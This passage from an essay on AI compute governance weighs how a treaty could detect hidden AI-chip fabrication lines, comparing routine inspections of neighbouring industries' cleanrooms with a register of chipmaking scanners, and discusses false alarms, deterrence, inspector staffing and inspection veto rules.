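False alarms limit how much an inspector can conclude from one visit. Suppose 2 percent of visits to honest plants turn up something suspicious, such as a used etching machine that still carries traces from a logic fab. Then 100 visits a year would produce about two false alarms. True discoveries are so rare under random selection that only about one alarm in 58 would be real, compared with about one in eight if inspectors use the shortlist.

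Those figures apply only if a violator exists. If the chance of that were only 5 percent, even the shortlist would produce about 140 alarms for each real one. The first response to an alarm should therefore be a second visit with more access, and any accusation should wait for the results of that visit.

Inspections can also deter a state from trying. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a model from cryptography in which a party decides whether to cheat based on the chance of detection multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught. Random visits give a 16 percent chance of detection over five years, so to deter a state, the loss would have to be about six times what the line was worth to it. With a 71 percent chance, the loss would have to be about 1.4 times the line's worth. A state that believes advanced AI will decide a war might risk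 either loss.

The visits would require few staff. If each took six inspectors four days, including travel, 100 visits would need 2,400 working days, or about 11 full-time inspectors at 220 working days a year. Baker reports that the IAEA made about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use now, but describes them as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The bigger difficulty would be political, because thousands of companies with no interest in AI chips would have to admit inspectors.

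### The case for tracking only the tools

A narrower treaty would set no rules for neighbouring industries and would instead track chipmaking tools, above all immersion and EUV scanners. Inspectors would keep a register of scanners and visit each one wherever it was. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on secret fabs as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. The draft by Scher and colleagues already goes far in this direction, since no state could sell or transfer equipment for making AI chips, even to another member, without the executive council's consent.

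Registering scanners has several advantages over inspecting factories. The register would contain hundreds or thousands of machines, whose purpose does not change as a building's does. Inspectors would never need to visit a display maker that has no scanner. The check would also be more direct, because finding a scanner in its registered place shows that it is not in a hidden line, whereas clearing one display plant reveals nothing about the others.

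Tool tracking should be enough in a country with few scanners and no companies able to make them. It is weakest in China, which has received about 343 immersion scanners and has begun to make its own. If a scanner went missing there, inspectors would know that something might be wrong but have no list of places to look. Japan would present a similar problem because Nikon makes scanners there.

The strongest objection to declaring plants is that a violator could put its chip line somewhere else. A state that knew inspectors were watching 2,000 commercial cleanrooms might build on a military base, which no industrial declaration would cover. The declarations would still make its task harder, because a commercial plant would no longer hide the line's power use and deliveries. They would hinder a state less if it could build freely on its own bases, and a large military power may be able to do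 so very freely.

The best compromise is probably to track tools everywhere and ask neighbouring industries only for the short cleanroom form. Inspectors would not visit these plants routinely, but they would have a right of access, like the one in the Additional Protocol, if a scanner went missing or a plant's records were inconsistent. This would give up the 28 percent yearly chance that comes with routine visits, but it would be much less intrusive. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that gives governments the authority to close its gaps quickly, and points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. If evidence of a hidden line appeared, the treaty body could begin routine visits, and it would already have a list of plants.

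A right of access would be of little use if the inspected state could veto inspections. A chip treaty that covered plants in neighbouring industries would need something like the OPCW's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The United States and China would each have to accept inspections they could not block, including at plants that make nothing the treaty forbids.
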